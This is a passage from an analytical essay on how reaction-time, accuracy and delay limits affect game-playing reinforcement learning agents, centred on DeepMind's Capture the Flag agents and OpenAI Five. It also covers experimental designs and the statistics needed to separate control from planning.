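Despite their coarser picture and controls, the agents were much faster than people at close range. On average, an agent tried to tag an opponent 258 ms after the opponent first came into view, while people took 559 ms. For successful tags, the averages were 233 ms for agents and 627 ms for people.

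These times come from full games and measure more than reaction speed. They include any time the player spent turning towards the opponent, so a player who was already facing the right way would seem to react faster. Jaderberg and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in response time between strong and average human players, so speed did not explain which people were good at the game. Among the agents, however, stronger ones generally responded faster.

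The agents also hit with 80% of their tag attempts, compared with 48% for people, but people had the advantage at long range. About 17% of human tags came from more than five map units away, compared with only 0.5% of the agents' tags, perhaps because distant opponents are hard to make out in the small picture the agents see.

In a tournament with 40 people experienced in first-person games, teams of two people captured on average 16 fewer flags per game than teams of two agents. Teams of two people never beat two agents, and teams of one person and one agent did so only 5% of the time.

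### The frozen test of accuracy

Jaderberg and colleagues tested how much the trained agents' performance depended on their aim by randomly discarding some of their successful tags. If the discarded tags still counted as attempts, discarding 40% of successful tags would lower accuracy from 80% to 48%, the human level.

The opponents in this test were a team of scripted bots called Bot 3, the middle of five skill levels. At full accuracy, the agents won 100% of their games against these bots. At 40% accuracy, which is below the human average, they still won 90%.

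This small drop may reflect a large loss of strength. Even if the agents' true win rate at full accuracy was only 99%, falling to 90% would be a loss of about 416 points on the chess Elo scale, enough to take an evenly matched team from winning half its games to winning about 8%. The lower accuracy might therefore have reduced the agents' win rate much more against opponents stronger than Bot 3.

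At human accuracy, the agents won more often against these bots than people did. The human win rate presumably comes from the two games that each participant played against Bot 3 before the tournament, when they had only just learned the rules. The supplement to the 2018 paper reports that the average margin in flags was comparable for the impaired agents and for people.

### Whether the frozen test also slowed reactions

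In the DeepMind blog post *Capture the Flag*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) wrote that they had artificially worsened the agents' reaction time as well as their accuracy, and found that these were "only one factor in their success".

DeepMind also applied the limits to agents that had already been trained. The 2018 supplement describes the test and states that the agents were not retrained. The technology site HEXUS reproduces what appears to be DeepMind's own caption for the results, which says that the reductions came "after training". A reader had already quoted the claim on Slashdot (2018) in July 2018, before the study of retrained agents was published.

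In this test, Jaderberg and colleagues discarded a share of the agents' attempts to fire, so a successful tag took longer on average. The agents still saw the game without added delay and could dodge, turn and run as quickly as before. If an agent tried again at its next decision, each discarded attempt delayed its shot by 67 ms.

The win rate against Bot 3 did not change until the average time to a successful tag exceeded 375 ms, and it had fallen to 85% at 448 ms. Even 448 ms is much faster than the human average of 627 ms. Discarding more than 90% of the tag attempts did not slow the response further. One likely reason is that the average left out encounters in which the agent never managed a tag.

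As quoted on Slashdot, DeepMind claimed that its agents outperformed people "even with human-comparable accuracy and reaction time". The published test supports this for accuracy, with Bot 3 as the common opponent, but not for reaction time, because the slowed agents still reacted faster than people.

Jaderberg and colleagues themselves call the results of both tests "only a lower-bound" on the agents' potential performance. Their reason, which is also the objection to frozen tests, is that an agent without retraining has to cope with physical conditions it never met in training.

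### Flags without opponents

A less noticed experiment in the same paper removes tagging altogether. In "fetch", two teammates collect flags on an unfamiliar map with no opponents, so fast and accurate shooting is worthless. Jaderberg and colleagues ran 10,000 matches and compared the average number of flags that each kind of agent scored:

| Agent | Trained on Capture the Flag | Trained on fetch |
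|---|---|---|
| FTW | 37 | 44 |
| FTW without its slower memory network | 23 | 30 |
| Scripted bots | 14 (no training) | – |

The FTW agents collected more than twice as many flags as the bots, which may explain how they could lose so many shots and still beat Bot 3. They could find their way around a new map and divide the work, and the frozen tests did not limit those abilities. People did not play fetch in this experiment, so we can't tell whether the agents were better at it than people.

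The fetch test also compares agents that had trained for the task with agents that had not, using the same measure for both. The tests of accuracy and speed lack this comparison. Training for fetch added seven flags for both kinds of FTW agent. The agents trained on Capture the Flag had presumably learned habits that are useless without opponents, such as guarding their own base, but their shortfall was modest. The full FTW agent without fetch training still beat the simpler one with it. However, removing the opponents does not limit the agents' mechanics, so the result may not carry over to a delay.

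### The retraining test

For the 2019 study, Jaderberg and colleagues trained new agents that always saw the game 267 ms late, a delay they describe as comparable to the reported reaction times of video game players. An agent makes four decisions in that time. If the new agents otherwise responded like the old ones, they would have tried to tag a new opponent after about 258 + 267 = 525 ms, close to the human 559 ms. But agents trained with a delay can learn to turn towards places where opponents are likely to appear, so the true figure may be lower.

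People won few games against these agents:

| Human players | Share of games won |
|---|---|
| Exploitability testers | 30% |
| Strong players | 21% |
| Intermediate players | 12% |

The exploitability testers' task was to look for weaknesses in the agents.

The delayed agents tagged opponents about as often as people did, but they captured, picked up and recovered more flags. Jaderberg and colleagues conclude that the agents had no advantage over people in tagging. The counts make it less likely that the agents won by tagging more opponents, and they are the best evidence in either study that something other than fast shooting won the games. The agents may still have aimed better than people, because an agent with better aim could make the same number of tags from fewer shots and spend the saved time on flags. A tag also matters more when the opponent is carrying a flag, and the totals combine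 those tags with all the others.

The blog post doesn't say whether the delayed agents learned from scratch or were finished agents that trained further with the delay. In the second case, they could have kept plans they had learned without the delay.

### The testers' 25% and 30%

Testers had also played the original agents and won 25% of their games. The small difference between this and the later 30% is not safe evidence that a human-length delay barely weakens an agent that has trained with it.

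The 25% comes from two professional games testers who played as a team, could talk to each other, and practised for twelve hours. Jaderberg and colleagues first had them play a fixed pair of agents on a single complex map. After six hours the testers were winning consistently. They had studied the agents' usual routes, drawn maps, and coordinated their captures to avoid those routes. The researchers then switched to a new random map for every game. The testers won 25% of those games and drew 6.3%.

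The blog post doesn't give the practice time, number of games or share of draws for the 30%. It also doesn't specify whether the maps changed or the same two people played. Draws could account for part of the difference, because the earlier result becomes 28% if a draw counts as half a win.

The number of games also matters. Four wins and one draw in 16 games would give exactly the earlier percentages, although larger totals would fit too. With so few games, a five-point difference would not be meaningful. Even with 100 games in each study, the difference would have a standard error of about six points.

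The other players' results suggest the delay may have hurt the agents more. In the 2018 tournament, people were on the winning side against two agents at most 5% of the time. Against the delayed agents, strong players won 21% of the time and intermediate players 12%. This comparison is loose too, because the later figures may include games in which people played on both sides.

The testers' success on the fixed map is better evidence about strategy than either percentage. The agents lost those games at full speed and accuracy because they kept using routes that their opponents had learned to avoid. A critic who thinks a good strategist should notice when a plan has stopped working could cite this result without needing a test that slows the agents.

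### Why the two tests don't give an adaptation gain

In the frozen tests, the original agents could beat mid-level bots even when they missed as often as people do. Retraining with much the same method produced agents that could beat strong players despite a delay as long as a human's. Together, these results make it unlikely that the agents won only because they shot quickly and accurately.

Subtracting one result from the other would not give the adaptation gain, however, because the original and the retrained agents faced different limits and different opponents:

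| Agents | Limit during the test | Opponents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without a limit | 40% accuracy | Bot 3 | Agents won 90% |
| Trained without a limit | 448 ms to a successful tag | Bot 3 | Agents won 85% |
| Trained with a 267 ms delay | 267 ms delay | Strong players | People won 21% |

The missing test would add the 267 ms delay to the original agents and have them play the same people. The agents might have done badly, as the frozen agents did in the StarCraft battles of Fu and colleagues. An FTW agent receives its own last action and has a memory, so it could in principle keep track of the four actions that haven't taken effect yet. But the original agents trained without the delay, so their training didn't require them to learn this.

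There is also no published result for agents trained with human accuracy. The delayed agents' aim was not limited, so their wins don't show how well the training method would do if agents were limited to both human speed and human accuracy.

### How the press described the retrained agents

Most reports treated the delayed agents as the original agents with a handicap. According to Tom's Hardware, DeepMind "slowed them down" and the agents still beat people. NDTV gives the testers' 25% and immediately adds that the agents remained superior when their reaction times were artificially slowed. HotHardware's *DeepMind's Crazy Good AI Is Now Demolishing Human Players In Quake III* implies the same by quoting a summary, attributed to the researchers, in which the agents' reaction times "were slowed".

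The mistake is understandable, since DeepMind had also slowed agents after training, though only in games against bots. But a reader of these reports would take the wins over people to show that the 2018 agents kept their skill when slowed, whereas the agents that beat people despite a delay had trained with it.

In the 2018 tournament, the FTW agents played at full speed and beat people by an average of 16 captures. Game Developer mistakenly reported that margin as the result "with inputs slowed to human levels".

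## Tests that separate control, planning and new learning

A frozen test and a retraining test together measure the adaptation gain, but they don't show how much of it comes from better control and how much from better plans. Researchers have made some of the further measurements needed to separate the two, mostly on robots and simulated bodies. Many have been proposed for game agents but not yet carried out.

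### Training at each limit and testing at each limit

The most complete design trains an agent at each limit and then tests every agent at every limit. The opponent pool, the network and the training method stay fixed, and only the training limit and the test limit change. With plans M and S from the earlier example, the smallest version looks like this:

| | Tested without the limit | Tested under the limit |
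|---|---|---|
| Trained without the limit | 90% | 40% |
| Trained under the limit | 75% | 65% |

Studies often leave out the retrained agent's win rate with the limit removed (the lower left cell). Measuring it requires more games but no further training.

When the retrained agent scores 75% at full speed, each agent does better than the other in the conditions it trained for. The original leads by 15 points at full speed, and the retrained agent leads by 25 under the limit. If the retrained agent scored 95% at full speed instead, it would be better in both conditions. That would mean the original's training missed a better policy, and part of the 25-point adaptation gain might have nothing to do with the limit.

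If the cell were 50%, the retrained agent would win less often with fast mechanics than with slow ones. If the limit is a delay, a program could hold back every order for as long as before, and the agent would win its usual 65%. The 15-point drop would therefore come from execution mismatch, because the agent still acts as if its orders arrived late. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also describes a way to use a policy trained for one delay at shorter delays.

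When the limit is an action cap, the cell can be uninformative. An agent that has learned to stay below the cap plays the same way after researchers remove the cap, so it wins 65% in both cells regardless of its plan.

Two published experiments tested delay-trained agents without the delay, with different results. Wen and colleagues' walking controllers, trained with a two-step delay, scored 206 points more than the original controllers under that delay but 847 fewer without it. In Fu and colleagues' Marine battles, agents trained with delays won 86.3% of battles without a delay, compared with 84.8% for agents trained without one. With 1,280 battles for each, that difference is about one standard error, so there is no sign that training with delays hurt the agents when the delay was removed. Fu and colleagues varied the delay during training, while Wen and colleagues kept it fixed, which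 may explain the different results, but the tasks and networks also differed.

For AlphaStar, only parts of the table exist. The seven agents trained under different action caps each seem to have played only under their own cap. Vinyals and colleagues also had a different agent, trained only by imitation, play against itself at caps from zero to twice the normal one. A full table for the seven agents would have 49 cells, of which seven are already filled. Filling the other 42 would require only playing games, which would take little compute compared with the training.

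Some studies test each policy only under the conditions it was trained in, as *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays* does. *Structural Equivalence and Learning Dynamics in Delayed MARL* (2026) instead trained simulated walkers with delayed observations and tested them, without retraining, with delayed actions. This transfer works in principle because the two delays are equivalent if the policy knows its pending actions. Scores fell as the delay grew, under both kinds of delay.

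The table can mislead if one training run goes badly, because that lowers a whole row. It also can't show whether an agent loses in unfamiliar conditions because of its control or its plans. The designs below address that more directly:

| Design | Held fixed | What changes | What it isolates | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control repair | The original policy and the limit | An added part corrects for the limit | Execution mismatch | Run on robots and simulated bodies; proposal for competitive games |
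| Plan forcing | The policy's parameters and the limit | The plan that researchers tell the agent to follow | Loss from choosing a worse plan than others the agent can play | Proposal |
| Brief further training | The limit and the training budget | Whether training starts from the old agent or a new one | The benefit of earlier learning | Run for new tasks; proposal for limits on game agents |
| Training across random limits | One set of parameters | The limit, from game to game | Loss from slower mechanics, with less mismatch | Run, including in small StarCraft battles |

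### Repairing control

Researchers would repair control under a delay by keeping the original policy unchanged and adding a predictor that estimates the present state for it. The predictor is trained only to forecast what happens next and gets no reward for winning, so its training doesn't encourage new plans. If the agent's win rate under the delay rises from 40% to 50%, execution mismatch accounted for at least 10 points of the drop that the delay caused.

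Firoiu and colleagues' predictive model for Melee doesn't provide this test, because they trained it together with the policy, whose plans could change at the same time. *Reinforcement Learning from Delayed Observations via World Models* (2024) doesn't provide it either, because one version of its agent acts on a prediction of the current state both during and after training.

*RAPAC-DP* (2026) comes closer. It freezes a robot policy, imposes a fixed delay, and trains a small addition that takes the pending actions into account. The addition has 2.6% as many parameters as the original policy in one set of tasks and 9.0% in another. Switching it off restores the original policy exactly. Wen and colleagues also made a control repair when they changed the connection between a frozen controller and its body, as described earlier, and this raised the score without any training.

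A repair has to address the cause of the mismatch between training and testing. *Homeward* (2026) corrects a robot's camera images to resemble the view the policy saw in training. When the robot acted on observations that were 0.25 seconds old, the frozen policies lost 15 to 48 points, and the policies with corrected images lost 38 to 70. Correcting the images did not remove the delay, and the robots repeated movements they had already made. The damage came from acting on old information rather than from the lost time. When the robot instead stood still during a 0.25-second pause, the scores with corrected images changed by only −3.7 to +1.2 points in the main comparison.

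Control repair can understate execution mismatch if the predictor is poor. Even a good predictor misleads the policy when the future is uncertain. If an enemy is equally likely to have gone left or right, averaging the two positions puts it in the middle, where it isn't. The frozen policy would treat this estimate as the enemy's true position and might attack an empty spot.

A repair can also make execution mismatch look larger than it is if it adds skill the agent never had. The additions in *RAPAC-DP* act throughout the original network, so they could change the robot's plan as well as its timing. Testing the repaired policy without a delay, as *RAPAC-DP* does, helps check for this. If the repaired policy beats the original in that test, some of the improvement isn't a correction for the delay.

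Another approach is to train a new policy to copy the original one. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* trains a policy that sees only old states and pending actions to imitate an expert that sees the current state. This should preserve a game agent's plan M while adapting its control, since the copy gets no reward for finding plan S. But the copy can't match the expert exactly, because it has less information.

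Action caps are harder to repair. A program could choose which of the agent's orders to send, but deciding which orders matter is partly strategic, so a good program would improve the agent's strategy as well as its control.

### Forcing a plan

Plan forcing tests whether an agent can already carry out a better plan than the one it chooses. AlphaStar suits this test because it was trained to follow strategy summaries. Vinyals and colleagues measured how closely it followed them using edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one build order into another.

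The proposed test would keep AlphaStar's parameters fixed, impose a limit, and tell the agent to follow each plan in a set. If it wins 40% of games when it chooses its own plan and 58% when researchers tell it to play plan S, at least 18 percentage points of the drop in its win rate come from its choice of plan.

Vinyals and colleagues did something similar when they trained the test agents with 17 hand-picked strategies and kept each agent's summary fixed throughout. But those agents learned their assigned plans during training, while the proposed test would give every plan to one agent that has already been trained.

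A poor result would be hard to interpret because it could have several causes. The agent might ignore the instruction, so researchers would need to check what it built. It might follow the build order but attack at the wrong time, since the summary covers what to build and not when to fight. A good plan could also fail because the agent's control was still unrepaired and its orders arrived late. Running each plan with and without control repair would help separate losses caused by poor control from the others.

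Trying many plans also makes the best one look better than it is. Suppose all 17 plans really win 40% of games under the limit, and the agent plays 200 games with each. Each measured win rate has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and the highest of the 17 would on average be about 1.8 standard errors above the true rate. The best plan would therefore appear to win about 46%. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the best plan from one set of games and measuring its win rate in another.

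### Brief further training

Researchers could also train the original agent briefly under the limit and compare it with a new agent that gets the same amount of training. If the original agent reaches 60% in two days while the new one reaches 20%, the original agent's earlier learning helped.

A trained agent can learn new strategies faster than one starting from scratch, because training has already taught it skills that are useful for almost any plan, such as how to recognize dangerous units and move an army. Adapting quickly to the limits therefore doesn't by itself show that the original agent already had the right strategy and only needed to adjust its control.

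In *TD-JEPA* (2025), agents that had already trained in simulated environments learned new tasks with much less experience than agents that started from scratch. Often the pretrained agents could learn a task without changing the part of the network that turns images into a description of the situation. They were partly reusing this general description rather than a ready-made solution.

There is also evidence that an agent can improve by using behaviours it already has. *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) examines whether a trained agent's existing behaviours include better ones than it first shows. Its methods adapt the agent within a handful of episodes, partly by searching among those behaviours. We would expect rapid improvement whether the agent was learning something new or finding a behaviour it already had.

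Invented probabilities show why speed is weak evidence. Suppose an agent recovers quickly 90% of the time if it already has the strategy, and 60% of the time if it has to learn it. Someone who thought the two cases equally likely should, after seeing a quick recovery, put the probability that the strategy was already there at

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 60%

Plan forcing would be stronger evidence, because the agent couldn't learn anything between games.

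The comparison also needs a third agent, the original after the same amount of extra training without the limit. If this agent also improves when tested under the limit, some of the recovery comes from training longer, not from adapting to the limit.

Further training under delay has been practical for robots. *Learning to Act While Waiting* (2026) applies it to existing robot policies and proves that standard Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning, can work with delayed observations. The shortfall from the best policy without delay is at most

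ω / (1 − γᵏ⁻ᵈ)

where ω measures how much the delay costs an ideal policy, k is the number of actions the robot plans at once, d is the delay in steps, and γ is the discount on later rewards. With γ = 0.99, k = 10 and d = 4, this is about 17 times ω. The result is reassuring if the delay costs an ideal policy almost nothing, but otherwise it allows a large loss.

### OpenAI Five: continued training and a fresh start

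OpenAI Five is the best-documented case of a game agent that kept training while its conditions changed. It plays Dota 2, in which two teams of five heroes each try to destroy the main building in the other's base. It learned by self-play, without records of human games, and beat the world champions, OG, 2–0 in April 2019.

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes one training run that lasted from June 2018 to April 2019. During the run, the researchers repeatedly enlarged the network, gave it new information and actions, and moved to new versions of the game. Starting again each time would have cost too much, so they developed a method they call surgery, which changes a trained network while preserving how it plays, and used it more than twenty times.

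In the simplest case, surgery requires the new policy π̂ to give every action the same probability as the old policy π:

π̂(o) = π(o) for every observation o

Suppose a layer of the network multiplies its inputs x by a table of weights W. To add new inputs x′, the researchers give them weights of zero:

Wx + 0x′ = Wx

The weights on the new inputs start at zero, so the inputs have no effect at first, but training can change the weights if the inputs are useful. The same method could add a list of pending orders to a trained agent's inputs before it trains further with a delay. The agent would start with exactly its old behaviour but could learn to use the list.

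Surgery can't preserve an agent's results when the game itself changes. Where possible, Berner and colleagues introduced such changes gradually, raising the share of training games that included them from 0% to 100%. They learned the value of this when they gave the agent control of "buyback" (paying to revive a dead hero immediately), which a hand-written program had handled before. The agent was worse at it at first. Because its teammates and opponents also misused buyback, the agent adapted its whole strategy to games full of these mistakes, and its overall skill dropped significantly.

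If researchers retrain an agent under a limit, such as a long delay, and impose it all at once, both sides will play clumsily at first. The agent may then abandon good plans because they don't work in clumsy games, and take a long time to rediscover them. So slow recovery is weak evidence that the agent lacked a good strategy.

OpenAI also changed the agent's reaction time. In June 2018, OpenAI (2018) reported an average of 80 ms. The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* (2018) quotes OpenAI's Greg Brockman, who calculated 82.5 ms from an average delay of 1.5 frames before the agent saw an event and one more frame before it could respond, at 33 ms per frame. Before a public match that August, OpenAI raised the reaction time to 200 ms and said it had seen no evidence of changes in gameplay. It attributed the agent's strength more to teamwork and coordination than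 to reflexes.

That statement doesn't establish the effect of the delay, because OpenAI gave no win rates before and after the change, and the same update added important parts of the game and more heroes. OpenAI also didn't say how long the agent had trained with the slower reactions. The agent won the match against a team of very strong players, four of whom had played professionally. OpenAI (2018) reported that it lost only the third game, for which the audience had deliberately picked bad heroes for it. The final version reacted in 167 to 267 ms, with an average of 217 ms.

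After the OG match, Berner and colleagues trained a new agent, Rerun, from scratch in the final version of the game. Training took about two months and used 150 ± 5 petaflop/s-days of computation, where one petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations per second for a day. That was about a fifth of the 770 ± 50 that OpenAI Five had used by the time it played OG. Rerun won more than 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five and was still improving when training stopped. The researchers report that OpenAI Five had levelled off at a lower skill.

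Continued training can therefore stall well below the level a new agent can reach. If researchers had looked only at OpenAI Five, they would have underestimated how well an agent could play under the new conditions. An agent that has trained for months without a limit could stall in the same way when it trains further under one.

But the comparison was not a clean test of this. Rerun benefited from training settings that the researchers had worked out during the first ten months. It also trained entirely on the final version of the game, whereas OpenAI Five switched to that version only 17 days before its training ended. Berner and colleagues note that agents have an advantage on the version they trained on. The changes to the game were mostly new rules, items and information, not limits on mechanics.

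Retraining from scratch has its own risks. Rerun could buy a powerful item called Divine Rapier from the beginning, and its skill fell as it started to use the item. After the researchers banned the item, Rerun kept improving. OpenAI Five had not had this problem, perhaps because it received the item only after it had learned to share rewards fully among its heroes. The order in which an agent meets new conditions can change what it learns, even if the final conditions are identical.

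### Training across many random limits

Researchers can train a single agent with a new limit drawn at random for every game, instead of training one agent for each limit. The goal is then to find the policy p with the highest average of W(p, c) over the limits c. *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* describes this as a practical way to prepare controllers for delays that vary or are unknown in advance.

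The finished agent can then play at each limit with the same parameters. Because it trained under all these limits, a falling win rate mostly reflects slower mechanics rather than unfamiliar conditions. Fu and colleagues came close to this design by training agents with varying delays.

However, training an agent with a delay doesn't guarantee that it will play well with that delay. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning under Random Observation Delays* (2025) trained several methods on delays drawn evenly from 0 to 20 steps, then tested them on delays of 0 to 10, 10 to 20, and close to 10. A good method should do better when delays are shorter. The paper's own method, DA-Dreamer, did much better with short delays and remained stable with long ones. The tests averaged scores over six environments, none of which involved playing against people.

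Another approach, used in *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays*, converts a random delay into an equivalent constant one, which any method designed for constant delays can handle. This beat existing methods on simulated control tasks. But an agent that always acts as if the delay were long can't take advantage of a short one, so its results are weak evidence about full-speed play.

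Training across limits can also distort an agent's strategy if the agent isn't told which limit applies. Suppose half the games have no limit and half have the limit from the M and S example. Plan M wins 65% on average and plan S wins 70%, so an agent that has to choose a plan before it can detect the limit should always play S. It then wins 75% of the games without a limit, where M would win 90%. Researchers could avoid this by giving the agent the current limit as an input. The agent might still be weaker at each limit than an agent trained for that limit alone, because it has to divide its training among all the limits.

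### How many games and training runs

All these designs depend on comparing win rates, which takes many games. Suppose one agent's true win rate is 65% and another's is 60%. Researchers want an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power), and they accept a 5% chance of reporting one when none exists (5% significance). The number of games for each agent is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

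where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level in a two-sided test and 0.84 to the 80% power. The terms in square brackets measure how much chance affects a single game. With p₁ = 0.65 and p₂ = 0.60,

n ≈ 7.85 × (0.2275 + 0.24) / 0.0025 ≈ 1,468

so each agent needs about 1,470 games. Detecting a difference of 10 points, between 65% and 55%, takes only about 370.

Comparing two differences takes more games. In the table of two training limits and two test limits, researchers might ask whether the test limit lowers the original agent's win rate by 5 percentage points more than it lowers the retrained agent's. This comparison uses four win rates instead of two, which doubles the variance for a given number of games per cell, so each cell needs roughly 2,900 games.

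These numbers apply to particular finished agents, so researchers also need several independent training runs to draw conclusions about training under a limit. Berner and colleagues repeated a small version of their training four times with identical settings, and the agents' ratings typically differed by about 2 points on TrueSkill, a rating system similar to Elo. On their scale, a lead of 8.3 points means winning about 80% of games, so a lead of 2 means winning about 58%. Chance variation between training runs could easily hide a real difference of 5 percentage points in win rate or create a false one.

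More games can't remove this luck. If the win rates of agents from identical training runs have a standard deviation of 4 points, the number of runs needed for each condition is about

m = 7.85 × 2 × 4² / 5² ≈ 10

even if researchers measure every agent's win rate perfectly. With training runs as large as Rerun, ten runs would take about 1,500 petaflop/s-days for each condition, or twice what OpenAI Five had used when it beat OG. Smaller games, such as the StarCraft battles that Fu and colleagues used, make repeated training much more affordable, but they leave less room for strategy.
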